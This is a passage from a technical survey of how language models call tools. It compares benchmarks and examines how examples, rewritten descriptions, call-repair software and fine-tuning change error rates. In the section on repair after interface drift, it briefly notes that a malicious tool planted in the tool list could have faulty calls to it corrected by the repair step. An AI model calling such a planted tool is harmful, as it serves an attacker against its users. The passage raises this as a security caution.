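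Temporary errors lowered the model's success by 23.7 points before training, 31.5 points after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 23.1 points after training with varied examples, even though the model had never practised on such errors. Zhou and colleagues emphasise the 27% reduction from 31.5 to 23.1 points, but varied examples mostly prevented the larger drop that ordinary reinforcement learning had caused. The model's success rate after an error did rise slightly above its starting level, from 37% to 41%.

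It achieved this result partly by giving up less often. Compared with the model trained on ordinary examples, it failed without making a second call about 240 times instead of 380, but failed with a wrong call about 460 times instead of 428. A test that nearly always rewards another attempt favours this behaviour. With a tool that sends messages or makes payments, the extra wrong calls could do more harm than giving up.

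The gain on misleading names is larger, but the model was trained on the same kinds of misleading names. In a separate run, Zhou and colleagues trained only on rewordings, typing errors and rival tools. Accuracy on misleading names rose from 18.8% to 23.0%, compared with 30.3% when a training set of the same size included such names. Training on only the other kinds of change therefore produced a little over a third as much improvement.

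## What prompts, examples and automatic repair recover without training

A model may misuse a tool because it lacks a skill or because the prompt omits something it needs, such as the date format the tool expects. A developer can supply missing information by editing the prompt, but a missing skill usually requires more training or a different model. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* suggests checking for missing information by asking whether an intern could use the function correctly with only what the model receives. Experiments that add information without changing the model roughly indicate how much of the zero-shot shortfall comes from the prompt.

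### Eight tools in 2023

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023) at the AI hardware company SambaNova made the fullest early comparison, though it is now dated. In *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*, they tested GPT-4 and three open models on eight tools. Their test, ToolBench, is unrelated to the collection of web APIs with the same name. The open models were LLaMA-30B and two code-writing models, StarCoder and CodeGen-16B. None of the three had been trained to follow instructions.

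One of the tools searches for houses using 15 functions that the researchers designed themselves. A model has to call functions to set the location, choose between buying and renting, set each criterion and then search, in that order. In zero-shot tests, GPT-4 got 77% of requests right, StarCoder got 7%, and LLaMA-30B and CodeGen got 0%.

On a simpler weather tool, which needs one call per request, the failures were of three kinds:

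| Weather requests | GPT-4 | LLaMA-30B | StarCoder | CodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that can't run, such as a call inside an explanation | 5% | 7% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong API | 0% | 22% | 22% | 30% |
| Wrong arguments | 14% | 32% | 23% | 63% |
| All failures | 19% | 61% | 68% | 93% |

The table lists a reply with several errors only under the first category that applies, so it understates how often the arguments were wrong. GPT-4 could pick the right weather API even without documentation, which suggests it had seen the service in training. Prior exposure can't explain its lead in house search, where the functions were new.

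Xu, Hong and colleagues tried three remedies:

- A system prompt told the model to write only code and gave it a template for the answer.
- A search program added three worked examples whose requests resembled the new one. The house-search pool had ten examples. None used exactly the same combination of functions as a test request, and three of the functions appeared in no example.
- Fine-tuning used data generated from templates. A developer wrote a request with blanks, such as "homes for sale in {location} with {num_beds} bedrooms", along with the matching calls, and software filled in the blanks. For house search, 100 templates gave 1,800 training examples.

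Writing the examples and templates took a developer about a day per tool. This table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded on six of the eight tools:

| Tool | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, examples | LLaMA-30B, zero-shot | System prompt only | Examples only | Tuning only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 81 | 93 | 39 | 50 | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Cat pictures | 97 | 96 | 49 | 88 | 84 | 94 | 94 |
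| House search | 77 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 85 | 87 |
| Trip booking | 92 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 88 | 86 |
| Google Sheets | 6 | 63 | 0 | 11 | 37 | 4 | 3 |
| Robot arm | | 81 | | | 34 | | 8 |

Used alone, the examples helped each open model on all eight tasks, tuning helped on seven, and the system prompt helped on four. The count for examples must include the robot arm, which had no zero-shot test. When the researchers removed one remedy at a time from the full system, tuning mattered most. Five to seven tasks got worse without tuning, three to five without the examples, and at most three without the system prompt.

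On the house-search task, much of the open models' deficit came from missing information. An example shows the required order of calls, and a model that gets the order wrong fails every request. Three examples narrowed the gap between LLaMA-30B and GPT-4 from 77 points to 31, even though GPT-4 improved too. StarCoder rose from 7% to 82% with examples alone, and to only 83% with all three remedies.

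The Google Sheets task more clearly separates a lack of information from a lack of ability. To change the price of beef in a table, for example, a model must work out that the price is in cell C2. Three examples raised GPT-4's score from 6% to 63%, so it already had most of the ability it needed. With the same examples, LLaMA-30B reached only 37%.

Fine-tuning seems to have undone that gain. With all three remedies, LLaMA-30B scored 3% on Google Sheets and StarCoder fell from 48% to 21%. The system prompt probably didn't cause this, because it had helped LLaMA-30B when used alone. The tuning data had only 118 samples for this tool, all built from its ten worked examples, so the models may have learned to imitate those examples instead of working out the answer. Scores therefore stayed low on the tasks that needed more reasoning, and on two of them LLaMA-30B would have done better with examples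 alone.

Models now learn from general tool training much of what they got from the examples in 2023. Qwen3-8B gets about 96% of BFCL's simple Python requests right with no examples. Ordinary instruction tuning alone probably didn't cause this change. In 2023, LLaMA-13B got 70% of the weather requests right with three examples, while Alpaca, a version tuned to follow instructions, got 62%. Xu, Hong and colleagues also found no clear benefit from instruction tuning in the other model families they compared.

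### Examples for current models

Current models have less need for examples that show the general form of a call, but examples can still help by showing conventions the schema leaves out. In Yu and colleagues' study of call arguments, such examples raised frontier models' scores by about seven points.

The gain can be larger when a tool has many such conventions. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, reports that example calls in the tool definition raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%. It illustrates the problem with a tool for creating support tickets. The schema declares the due date as a string, which allows both "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024". It also doesn't specify whether a user's ID looks like "USR-12345" or "12345", or when to fill in the nested contact details. Three example calls resolve these ambiguities: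 a critical bug report with every field filled in, a feature request with fewer fields, and a ticket with only a title.

The 18-point gain comes from internal tests that Anthropic doesn't describe, so it is evidence that examples can help a lot, but weaker evidence of how much they usually help. Anthropic expects examples to help little with tools that have one obvious argument, or with standard formats such as email addresses.

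Examples help less if the model already knows what they show. In *MCP-Zero* (2025), models describe the tool they need so that a search program can find it. Giving the model one example improved the search only marginally, perhaps by showing the model that it should write `filesystem_read` instead of the vaguer "read the file".

In mid-2025, Anthropic told developers to prioritise descriptions over examples. A 2026 version of its documentation still puts descriptions first but recommends considering examples for tools with nested or format-sensitive inputs. OpenAI suggests examples for recurring failures but warns, without figures or explanation, that they may make reasoning models worse. Both companies could be right if examples mainly supply conventions, since an example that contains nothing new makes the prompt longer and may lead the model to copy irrelevant details.

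### Rewriting the descriptions

A better tool description can sometimes correct a model's recurring error. When Anthropic launched Claude's web search tool, Claude kept adding "2025" to its searches, which biased the results. Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool's description, according to its *Writing effective tools for agents*.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) automated such edits in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*. They trained Qwen3-4B to rewrite descriptions, using records of successful and failed calls to 991 tools, and left the models that call the tools unchanged. For a new tool, the rewriter takes only the original description and schema as input.

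In one example, a tool finds the year a scientific work was published. Asked about Newton's law of universal gravitation, the model passes "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title. When the tool's description specifies that it needs the full title, the model passes *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* instead.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 got every step of a request right. The test supplied the correct call after any mistake, so an early error did not affect later steps. The middle column shows results with tool descriptions that a language model rewrote using general guidelines, without special training.

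| Test | Original | General guidelines | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, one step | 59.2% | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| StableToolBench, several steps | 33.5% | 41.5% | 44.6% |
| RestBench, film database | 49.5% | 58.0% | 74.9% |
| RestBench, Spotify | 34.9% | 45.7% | 49.3% |

The gains are large when a model must choose among dozens of related tools over several steps. They are small on single steps and on BFCL's single requests, where they were 2.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. With up to 150 extra tools in the list, the trained rewriter's descriptions raised GPT-4.1's success rate on StableToolBench by an average of 61% in relative terms, compared with the original descriptions.

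These results make it harder to distinguish missing information from missing ability. The rewriter has no documentation for a new tool, so it can add only what it can infer. For a tool that scores how walkable an address is, the original description was just "Get Walk Score". The rewriter's additions included the rule that latitude must lie between −90 and 90, which GPT-4.1 presumably also knows. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from stating what a model could have worked out but didn't. The rewriter can also guess wrong, and Guo and colleagues did not measure how often it adds a restriction that the tool doesn't have.

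Better descriptions can help more than fine-tuning when the tools are new. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned the 4B model to call StableToolBench's training tools, then tested it on RestBench. Fine-tuning raised its score only from 54.1% to 55.0%. Rewriting the descriptions without fine-tuning raised it to 62.1%, and doing both raised it to 62.9%. Oddly, the 4B model's starting score is higher than GPT-4.1's on either half of RestBench, so the two models' scores may not be comparable.

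A prompt for rewriting tool descriptions has to suit the model that will read them. GPT-4.1 did worse on StableToolBench with descriptions rewritten by EasyTool, an older method built for models such as Vicuna-30B, than with the original descriptions.

A developer who has a record of past mistakes doesn't need a trained model to rewrite tool descriptions. In *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) studied a Microsoft chat assistant that passes each request to one or more of nine skills, which work much like tools. A language model first wrote a description from the skill's name alone. Given requests that had wrongly gone to the skill and requests that should have gone to it but didn't, the model then rewrote the description once. Routing with the rewritten descriptions had an F1 score of 79.2%, compared with 79.4% for hand-tuned ones. For the one skill that the researchers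 timed, manual tuning took 120 minutes and the automatic pipeline took 3.8 minutes.

But this test left little room for improvement. The first draft, written from the name alone, already scored 78.4%, and each run changed only one skill's description while the other eight kept their tuned versions. The same study includes a better test, with about 16,000 web APIs. When each request came with a fixed list of 3 to 15 tools, rewriting the descriptions added less than a point to a score of about 91%. When software first had to find 20 candidates among all 16,000 by their descriptions, rewriting added about 4.5 points to a score of about 70%. Up to ten rounds of rewriting worked hardly better than one.

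No description can distinguish two tools that do the same job. Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues found that one sign of this problem is a new description that works on the requests used to write it but much less well on others. The developer then has to change the tools or add a rule for choosing between them.

Many public tool descriptions are flawed. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. It found repeated tool names in 73% of cases and thousands of descriptions with faulty information about arguments or none about results. Models choosing among equivalent services picked the one with a standard-compliant description 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

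A developer can also leave most tool descriptions out of the prompt until the model searches for them. In Anthropic's internal tests with large collections of tools, this raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5.

### Repairing calls after an interface changes

Better descriptions and examples help before the model writes a call. Software can also check the finished call and prompt the model to correct it. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested this in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, using tools whose interfaces had changed but which still did the same thing.

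The researchers edited tool descriptions, renamed or reordered arguments, and added distractor tools with overlapping descriptions. One of the description edits was to add an outdated example that used an argument's old name. For instance, if a developer renamed `city` to `location` in `get_weather`, the description might still contain a sample call with `city`.

Their repair method, SchemaShield-Lite, works as follows:

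1. The model writes a call using the changed interface.
2. A program checks the tool's name, the required arguments and their structure. A valid call goes through unchanged.
3. If the call doesn't name a tool, the model tries again with the list of available tools.
4. If the call is still invalid, the model receives the request, the faulty call, a list of the errors and a compact summary of the tool. It then writes one new call, which the software can restrict to that tool.

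In the Oslo example, the program would report that `location` is missing, and the model would only have to supply it.

The main tests used Qwen3.5-9B on 200 single requests from BFCL and 300 group conversations from DICE-BENCH, where the model has to gather a tool call's arguments from different turns. Automatic repair raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5% on BFCL and from 71.7% to 81.3% on DICE-BENCH.

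On BFCL, the changes had broken 45 calls that the model got right with the original interface. Repair fixed 33 of them and 12 others that the model had also got wrong before the changes. By these counts, accuracy with the original interface was at most 80.5%, so repair made up for the whole loss. On DICE-BENCH, repair fixed 19 of the 22 broken calls and 10 others.

A second attempt alone helped much less. These figures come from separate runs, so they differ slightly from the ones above:

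| What the model got after its first call | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first call only) | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| The same prompt again | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| A notice that the call was invalid, and the tools' names | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| Validation and repair | 81.3% | 79.5% |

Repeating the prompt is a weak comparison because the researchers had turned off random sampling, so the model would usually give nearly the same answer again. The notice with the tools' names is a fairer comparison, but it recovered only a small part of the loss, so the model seems to need to know what was wrong with its call.

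### Why distractor tools did the most damage

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also made each kind of change separately on DICE-BENCH:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Arguments only | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| One distractor tool only | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% |

The first two drops amount to four and two conversations out of 300, which could easily be chance. The distractor accounts for nearly all of the combined loss. This fits the earlier evidence that models handle reworded descriptions well but similar tools badly. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because every original conversation came with a single tool, so adding a distractor made the model choose between tools for the first time.

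The longer list seems to have made the model leave out arguments or the tool's name more often than it made the model choose the wrong tool. In the researchers' own counts, the program flagged 20 of the 22 broken calls on DICE-BENCH and all 45 on BFCL as invalid or incomplete, whereas a complete call to the wrong tool would normally pass validation. Omissions would also explain why such a simple repair worked so well. The researchers instead attribute the damage to confusion about which tool to use.

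Clearer information at the start may prevent many of these failures. When the model saw the compact summary before its first call, it scored 81.0% on BFCL without any repair, compared with 64.0% when it did not. However, these runs used the benchmark's correct tool as the target, so the summary may have revealed which tool to choose.

### How far repair carries over, and what it costs

The same method raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger model from the same family, from 63.5% to 84.5% on the changed BFCL requests. Llama-4-Scout improved only from 63.5% to 66.5%, because it often failed to name a tool even on the second attempt. For GPT-4o-mini, the changes lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 84.0% and repair brought it back to 86.0%, but differences this small could be due to chance.

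Repair of this kind probably helps frontier models little on interfaces that haven't changed. Yu and colleagues found that only 2.1% of such models' failed calls broke the schema, and a validator doesn't catch the rest. Repair never broke a correct call in the main tests, which is unsurprising because it acts only on calls that have already failed the validator's check.

The method uses fewer resources than training, but it adds tokens and time to requests. About 16% of DICE-BENCH items and 32% of BFCL items needed a repair, which raised total token use by about 33% and 47%, respectively, over the first calls alone. In a timed run on BFCL, first calls took about 9 seconds, and repair added an average of about 3.5 seconds per request.

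Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed the tool changes in their test themselves, so the mix may not match the changes developers make. They compared the mix with 11 real entries in the Notion and Stripe change logs. Six entries matched the test's changes to tool descriptions or arguments, three resembled its added tools, and two were larger redesigns that the test doesn't cover. They also warn that repair could hide an attack. If someone adds a malicious tool to the list and the model makes a faulty call to it, the repair software will help the model correct that call too.

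## Which errors fine-tuning removes, and which it leaves

Unlike better prompts and repair software, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. It uses either examples of correct calls or scores for the model's own attempts. In most of the studies below, fine-tuning nearly eliminates unreadable calls and sharply reduces missed ones. It less reliably improves the choice of tool and the argument values, which account for most remaining errors.

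### Learning from correct calls

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate correct replies. Google's *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions* describes a typical dataset, which trains a model to control a phone. Each example contains the definitions of seven tools, a system prompt with the current date and time, a request such as "turn on the flashlight", and the call the model should write.

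Training makes that call more probable, one token at a time. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the correct call, training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model already gives it a probability of 100%, and about 4.6 if the probability is 1%.

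The training loss usually covers only the tool call. Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues (2026) computed it this way in *From Language to Action in Arabic*, where they trained a small model to call tools in Arabic. If the loss covered the prompt too, the model would also learn to reproduce schemas and users' questions. Developers often leave out tool results as well, because the model never has to write those either. The choice may not matter much, since *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports low error rates both when the loss covered the full text and when it covered only part, with slightly lower rates for the latter.

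The loss gives every token the same weight, but some tokens are much easier to learn. Most of the Oslo call consists of brackets, quotation marks and names that are the same in every call to `get_weather`, so they soon become predictable, whereas the city changes with each request. This is probably one reason fine-tuning corrects the format of calls more readily than their content.

A training run can also finish without an error and teach the model nothing useful. In early runs, Nacar and colleagues included every tool's definition in each prompt. This made the prompts about 4,900 tokens long, but the training set-up accepted only 2,048. It cut off the text before the correct call, so the model never saw the answer it was supposed to learn. The team then included only five tools in each example, the correct one and four chosen at random, which shortened the typical prompt to about 800 tokens.

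Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, the cheaper method mentioned earlier, keeps each large weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but with a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together have only about 131,000. Nacar and colleagues trained about 5% of the parameters in an experimental version of their model, using LoRA with a rank of 64. They updated all the weights in the main version because partial training had produced unstable tool names and arguments in preliminary tests.

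### Learning from scored attempts

In reinforcement learning, software scores the model's own calls. GRPO, described earlier, compares several attempts at the same request. If attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. *VerlTool* (2025) describes GRPO as a variant of PPO, an older method, but without the critic. A critic is a second model that estimates how much reward to expect.

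A reward is checkable if ordinary software can compute it, for example by comparing the call with a reference. *ToolRL* (2025) adds a format score of 0 or 1 to a correctness score between −3 and 3. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, measure correctness as

$$s = 0.2\,s_{\text{name}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{key}} + 0.5\,s_{\text{val}}.$$

Here $s_{\text{name}}$ is 1 if the tool is right and 0 otherwise. The second term, $s_{\text{key}}$, is an F1 score for the argument names, so it penalises both missing and extra arguments. The last, $s_{\text{val}}$, is the share of correct values among the arguments that appear in both the call and the reference. Applied to the Oslo request, the formula gives these scores:

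| Call | Tool name | Argument names | Values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Unit left out | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Wrong tool, same arguments | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Fahrenheit instead of Celsius | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Partial credit lets the model learn from requests on which every attempt is at least slightly wrong, but it can score a worse attempt above a better one. The call without a unit breaks the schema, yet it scores higher than the call in Fahrenheit. So does a call to the wrong tool, a problem *MATCH* (2026) addresses by giving credit for arguments only if the tool's name is right. These flaws matter most when no attempt is fully correct, since a correct call still gets the highest score.

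### How the errors shifted in API-Bank

*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows how fine-tuning changes the mix of errors. Its scores are too old to show what current models can do, but few later studies break errors down so fully. The paper fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model not trained to use tools, on 1,888 conversations generated by ChatGPT, and called the result Lynx. On a test with 73 working tools and human-written conversations, Alpaca got 15% of calls right, Lynx 40%, GPT-3.5 47% and GPT-4 60%.

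Li and colleagues also list each model's errors, but the lists aren't directly comparable. Lynx's percentages add up to 100%, so they are shares of its errors. Alpaca's add up to 85%, which is also the share of calls it got wrong, so they may be shares of all calls. They could also be shares of its errors with one category missing, because Alpaca's list has no entry for calls that caused an exception when they ran. The table below converts the published lists to shares of all calls and gives Alpaca's results under both readings.

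| Outcome | Alpaca, if the list covers all calls | Alpaca, if the list covers errors only | Lynx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| No call | 37% | 31% | 3% |
| Unreadable format | 24% | 20% | 4% |
| Wrong or invented tool name | 16% | 14% | 37% |
| Invalid or missing arguments | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| Exception, or not listed | | 12% | 10% |

Missed and unreadable calls together fell from more than half of all calls to 7% under either reading of the unlisted 12%, while wrong or invented names more than doubled. Argument errors fell from 20% to 16% if the unlisted 12% were exceptions caused by bad arguments, but otherwise rose from 9% to 16%.

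Wrong names may have risen because Lynx wrote more readable calls, rather than because it was worse at choosing tools. Alpaca wrote readable calls less than half of the time, and only those could have a wrong name. Among readable calls, 40% of Lynx's had the wrong name, compared with 40% or 28% of Alpaca's, depending on the interpretation. Training did introduce one new error, in which Lynx sometimes called tools that it had seen in training but that were not in the prompt.

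Much of Lynx's improvement came from writing readable calls more often. If Alpaca had written them as often as Lynx, and had got the same share of them right as before, it would have scored between 29% and 36%. That increase would account for between just over half and about four fifths of Lynx's 24-point gain. The estimate assumes that the requests Alpaca failed to attempt were no harder than the rest.

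The lists probably don't cover every failure. Lynx's percentages fit a total of 189 errors, but a 60% failure rate over the benchmark's 753 calls would mean about 450. If all 189 come from the simplest part of the test, where Lynx failed half the time, wrong names would make up about 31% of calls instead of 37%, which is still about twice Alpaca's share.

### The same shift in newer models

Nacar and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 when they fine-tuned FunctionGemma, a Google model with 270 million parameters and general tool training, on about 41,000 Arabic requests.

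| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Unreadable format | 80.7% | 0.8% |
| Invented tool or needless call | 0.04% | 24.7% |
| Wrong tool | 3.3% | 23.6% |
| Wrong arguments | 5.4% | 20.2% |

Each column adds up to only about 90%, and the researchers don't explain the rest. They also report that the tuned model named the right tool for 62% to 76% of requests, depending on the dialect, which is hard to reconcile with this table unless the table covers a different set of requests. In both sets of results, unreadable calls almost disappear after fine-tuning.

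Here fine-tuning also improved the content of the calls. Before fine-tuning, about 5% of the calls to the right tool had the right arguments, and afterwards half did. The model's earlier training had included tool calling, but presumably little in Arabic, so the model had more to learn than the call format.

Other studies find that format errors become rare while errors of judgment remain. After Emanuilov's fine-tuning in Bulgarian, wrong arguments became the most common error in the stronger models. Hermes-3, a tool-specialised model related to Llama-3.1-8B, made far fewer type errors than Llama but about as many value errors. In *FinToolSyn* (2026), a 14B model trained on financial conversations made format errors in only 1.7% of cases, compared with 9.9% for GPT-4o, and never invented a tool. But it made a call in 56.8% of cases where no tool was needed. *FinToolSyn* attributes this to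 training data full of tool use. Nacar and colleagues included requests with no suitable tool in their training data, and report that their model declined all such requests in the test.

The training method also affects which errors remain. On tasks that need several calls, *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning substantially increased wrong choices of function, while GRPO reduced every type of error. Imitating examples seems to have made the model call functions more often but less accurately.

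Which errors fine-tuning removes also depends on model size. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Before training, the two smallest had a lot of trouble choosing tools, and training improved their argument values little, if at all. The 7B and 8B models already chose tools well and mainly learned to fill in the arguments.

### When the model can already call tools

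FunctionGemma is a modern example of fine-tuning on the same tools that appear in the test. Google's launch announcement, *FunctionGemma* (2025), reports that fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on unseen phone requests from 58% to 85%. This is a gain of 27 points, and it cut the error rate by almost two thirds, from 42% to 15%. Google DeepMind's *FunctionGemma* page gives the improvement as 47%, which is the relative gain in accuracy.

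The starting model had already been trained to call tools. Unsloth's *functiongemma-270m-it*, a copy of the developer's documentation, lists public tool definitions and conversations with tool calls among the model's training data. Without further training, the model gets 63.5% of BFCL's curated requests with several tools right. Gemma-3-1B, which is almost four times as large, reached only 38.5% with the prompts tested by Taheri and colleagues. General tool training had therefore probably given the model much of its tool-calling ability before anyone fine-tuned it for phones.

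Google doesn't break down the phone results by type of error, so we can't tell which errors the extra training corrected. With only seven tools, the model may have learned their exact conventions, such as how to write the time of a calendar event. It may also still have been learning to choose and call tools more reliably, since it fails over a third of ordinary requests.

A model with tool training can still lack facts about a particular workplace. *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma* (Ji, 2026) describes an assistant with two search tools, one for a company's internal documents and one for Google. It should search the internal documents when asked about the reimbursement limit for travel meals. The original model often picked the wrong tool or offered to discuss the policy instead of searching. After fine-tuning, it sent such questions to the internal search. The prompt could also state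 this rule, but Ji doesn't test that.

Ji also warns against sorting the examples by tool and then using the first half for training and the second for testing. The model is then trained on only one tool and tested on only the other, so its low score is a result of the split and doesn't show how well it can learn.

### Self-play without outside examples

Tool-R0 tests how far a model can improve without any examples from outside. Acikgoz and colleagues made two copies of the same instruction-tuned model, a generator and a solver, and trained them in three rounds:

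1. The generator writes a request, a list of tools and the correct call. It earns the most when the solver succeeds on between a quarter and three quarters of eight attempts, and gets no credit for difficulty if the solver never succeeds.
2. The trained generator writes 10,000 tasks. Software removes duplicates and doubtful answers and keeps 2,000 tasks, ordered from easy to hard.
3. The solver practises on these tasks with GRPO, using the reward described earlier. The next round starts from the improved solver.

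The table gives average accuracy over five tool-calling benchmarks. These averages are recalculated from the individual scores because the published ones are off by up to two points.

| Model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.5% | 31.1% | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.9% | 47.3% | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.8% | 48.6% | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.9% | 42.5% | 4.6 |

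The two smallest models gained by far the most, and the 1.5B model ended up close to the 3B one. Training time may explain part of the difference in gains. When Acikgoz and colleagues extended self-play to five rounds, the smaller models stopped improving after about the third, while the 3B model was still improving.

Self-play almost eliminated format errors, which were already fairly rare. It also nearly halved structural errors, such as choosing the wrong tool, making the wrong number of calls or adding arguments. Wrong values and missing arguments became less common too, but they were the largest group of remaining errors.

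Acikgoz and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model on four existing datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples. Its average scores ranged from 43.6% to 46.1%, slightly below the 47.3% from self-play. They conclude that a model can create a better curriculum for itself than people can. But the lead over the best dataset is only about one point, and they don't report how much scores vary between runs.

The averages also don't show how much the results varied by benchmark. Training on the dataset with 210,000 examples produced a score of 51.9% on NexusRaven, one of the five benchmarks, compared with 34.6% for self-play. On Seal-Tools, self-play reached 83.0%, ten points above the best dataset. Outside examples therefore seem to provide something that self-play doesn't on some tests. Consistent with this, the model did better with self-play followed by training on one of the datasets than with either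 alone.

### Teaching a skill or bringing it out

A model that calls tools better after training may have learned a new skill, or it may use an existing one more often. Tool-R0 is evidence for the second explanation. Its reward steers the task generator towards tasks that the solver can already solve sometimes, and no outside source supplies the answers. When the 1.5B model practised on tasks from its own untrained generator, it still gained about 17 of the 23 points reported for the full method.

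The starting models had also almost certainly been trained on tool calls already, since Qwen2.5 models have their own notation for them. "From zero data" therefore describes only the self-play stage. Several rounds of self-play could still produce a new skill, because each round makes slightly harder tasks solvable.

Experiments that improved calls without training support the same explanation. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) gave tools names that a model was likely to know from its initial training. With Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced calls to plausible but non-existent tools by 80% and confusion between similar tools by 24%. The model evidently had much of the required ability, and unfamiliar names caused many of its errors. In the April 2025 experiment on five small models, including three examples in the prompt also made most of DeepSeek-Coder's calls readable.

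Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested the question more directly by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If training only makes a model use an existing skill more often, the trained model should do better on a single attempt, but the original should catch up when both get many attempts. If training teaches a new skill, the trained model should stay ahead.

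Qwen2.5-7B was trained to use a search tool on 200 questions, once by supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO. The hardest test had 100 questions that need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The original model solved 77 of them at least once in 64 attempts. After GRPO it solved 81, gaining five and losing one. After supervised fine-tuning it solved 73, gaining three and losing seven.

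Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extended what the model could do, but a net gain of four questions is weak evidence. On a control set of 100 mathematics problems attempted without tools, the model trained with GRPO also gained three and lost three. Nor does failing 64 times prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 1% chance per attempt would fail all 64 about half the time. On a single attempt, the trained model did slightly worse than the original on the two-search questions (33.5% against 36.3%).

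The difference between the two training methods is better supported. Nine questions were solvable only after GRPO, and one only after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning also made the model's searches much less varied. Over 64 attempts at a question, it tried about 15 different search sequences on average, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 after GRPO. Imitating one correct solution per question seems to have replaced other approaches that sometimes worked. Zhai and colleagues found that GRPO mostly shifted probability among strategies the original model already used, which is closer to bringing out a skill than teaching one.

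For some kinds of error, counting successes over many attempts can't show whether a model already had the ability before training. In Ji's example, a model that picks between the two search tools at random will soon find the right one, so it would seem to know the company's policy already. But training clearly teaches it something new, a fact about the workplace rather than a general skill. For format errors and missed calls, most of the evidence suggests that a model with some tool practice already has the ability to get them right. The Arabic results are harder to classify, because the model may have learned to connect Arabic requests with a skill it already had in English.

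### Whether small tuned models beat large general ones

In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (December 2025) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a 2022 model with 350 million parameters, on 187,542 examples from ToolBench, the collection of web APIs. They reported that it passed 77.6% of the test's requests, far more than much larger models did. ChatGPT passed 26%.

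The large models in this comparison date from the time of the original benchmark. *ToolLLM* (2023), which introduced ToolBench, tested several of the same systems and reported much higher scores for them. In both studies, some systems followed a single line of reasoning, while others used a search method that can abandon a failed path and try another.

| System | Jhandi and colleagues | *ToolLLM* |
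|---|---|---|
| Tuned OPT-350M | 77.6% | |
| ChatGPT, single path | 26.0% | 40.2% |
| ChatGPT, with search | | 64.8% |
| GPT-4, with search | | 71.1% |
| ToolLLaMA-7B, single path | 16.3% | 29.0% |
| ToolLLaMA-7B, with search | 30.2% | 66.7% |

The December 2025 comparison omits the strongest systems from 2023 and all frontier models from 2025. The small model's reported lead over ChatGPT is 52 points, but its lead over the 2023 figure for GPT-4 would be about 6 points. The 6-point lead is itself unreliable, because the scoring conditions probably differed.

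OPT-350M had also been trained on almost 190,000 examples of ToolBench's format of thought, action and input, while ChatGPT had to follow it without such training. The format matters a great deal on this test. *ToolLLM* reports that Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-tuned models without training in tool use, passed no requests.

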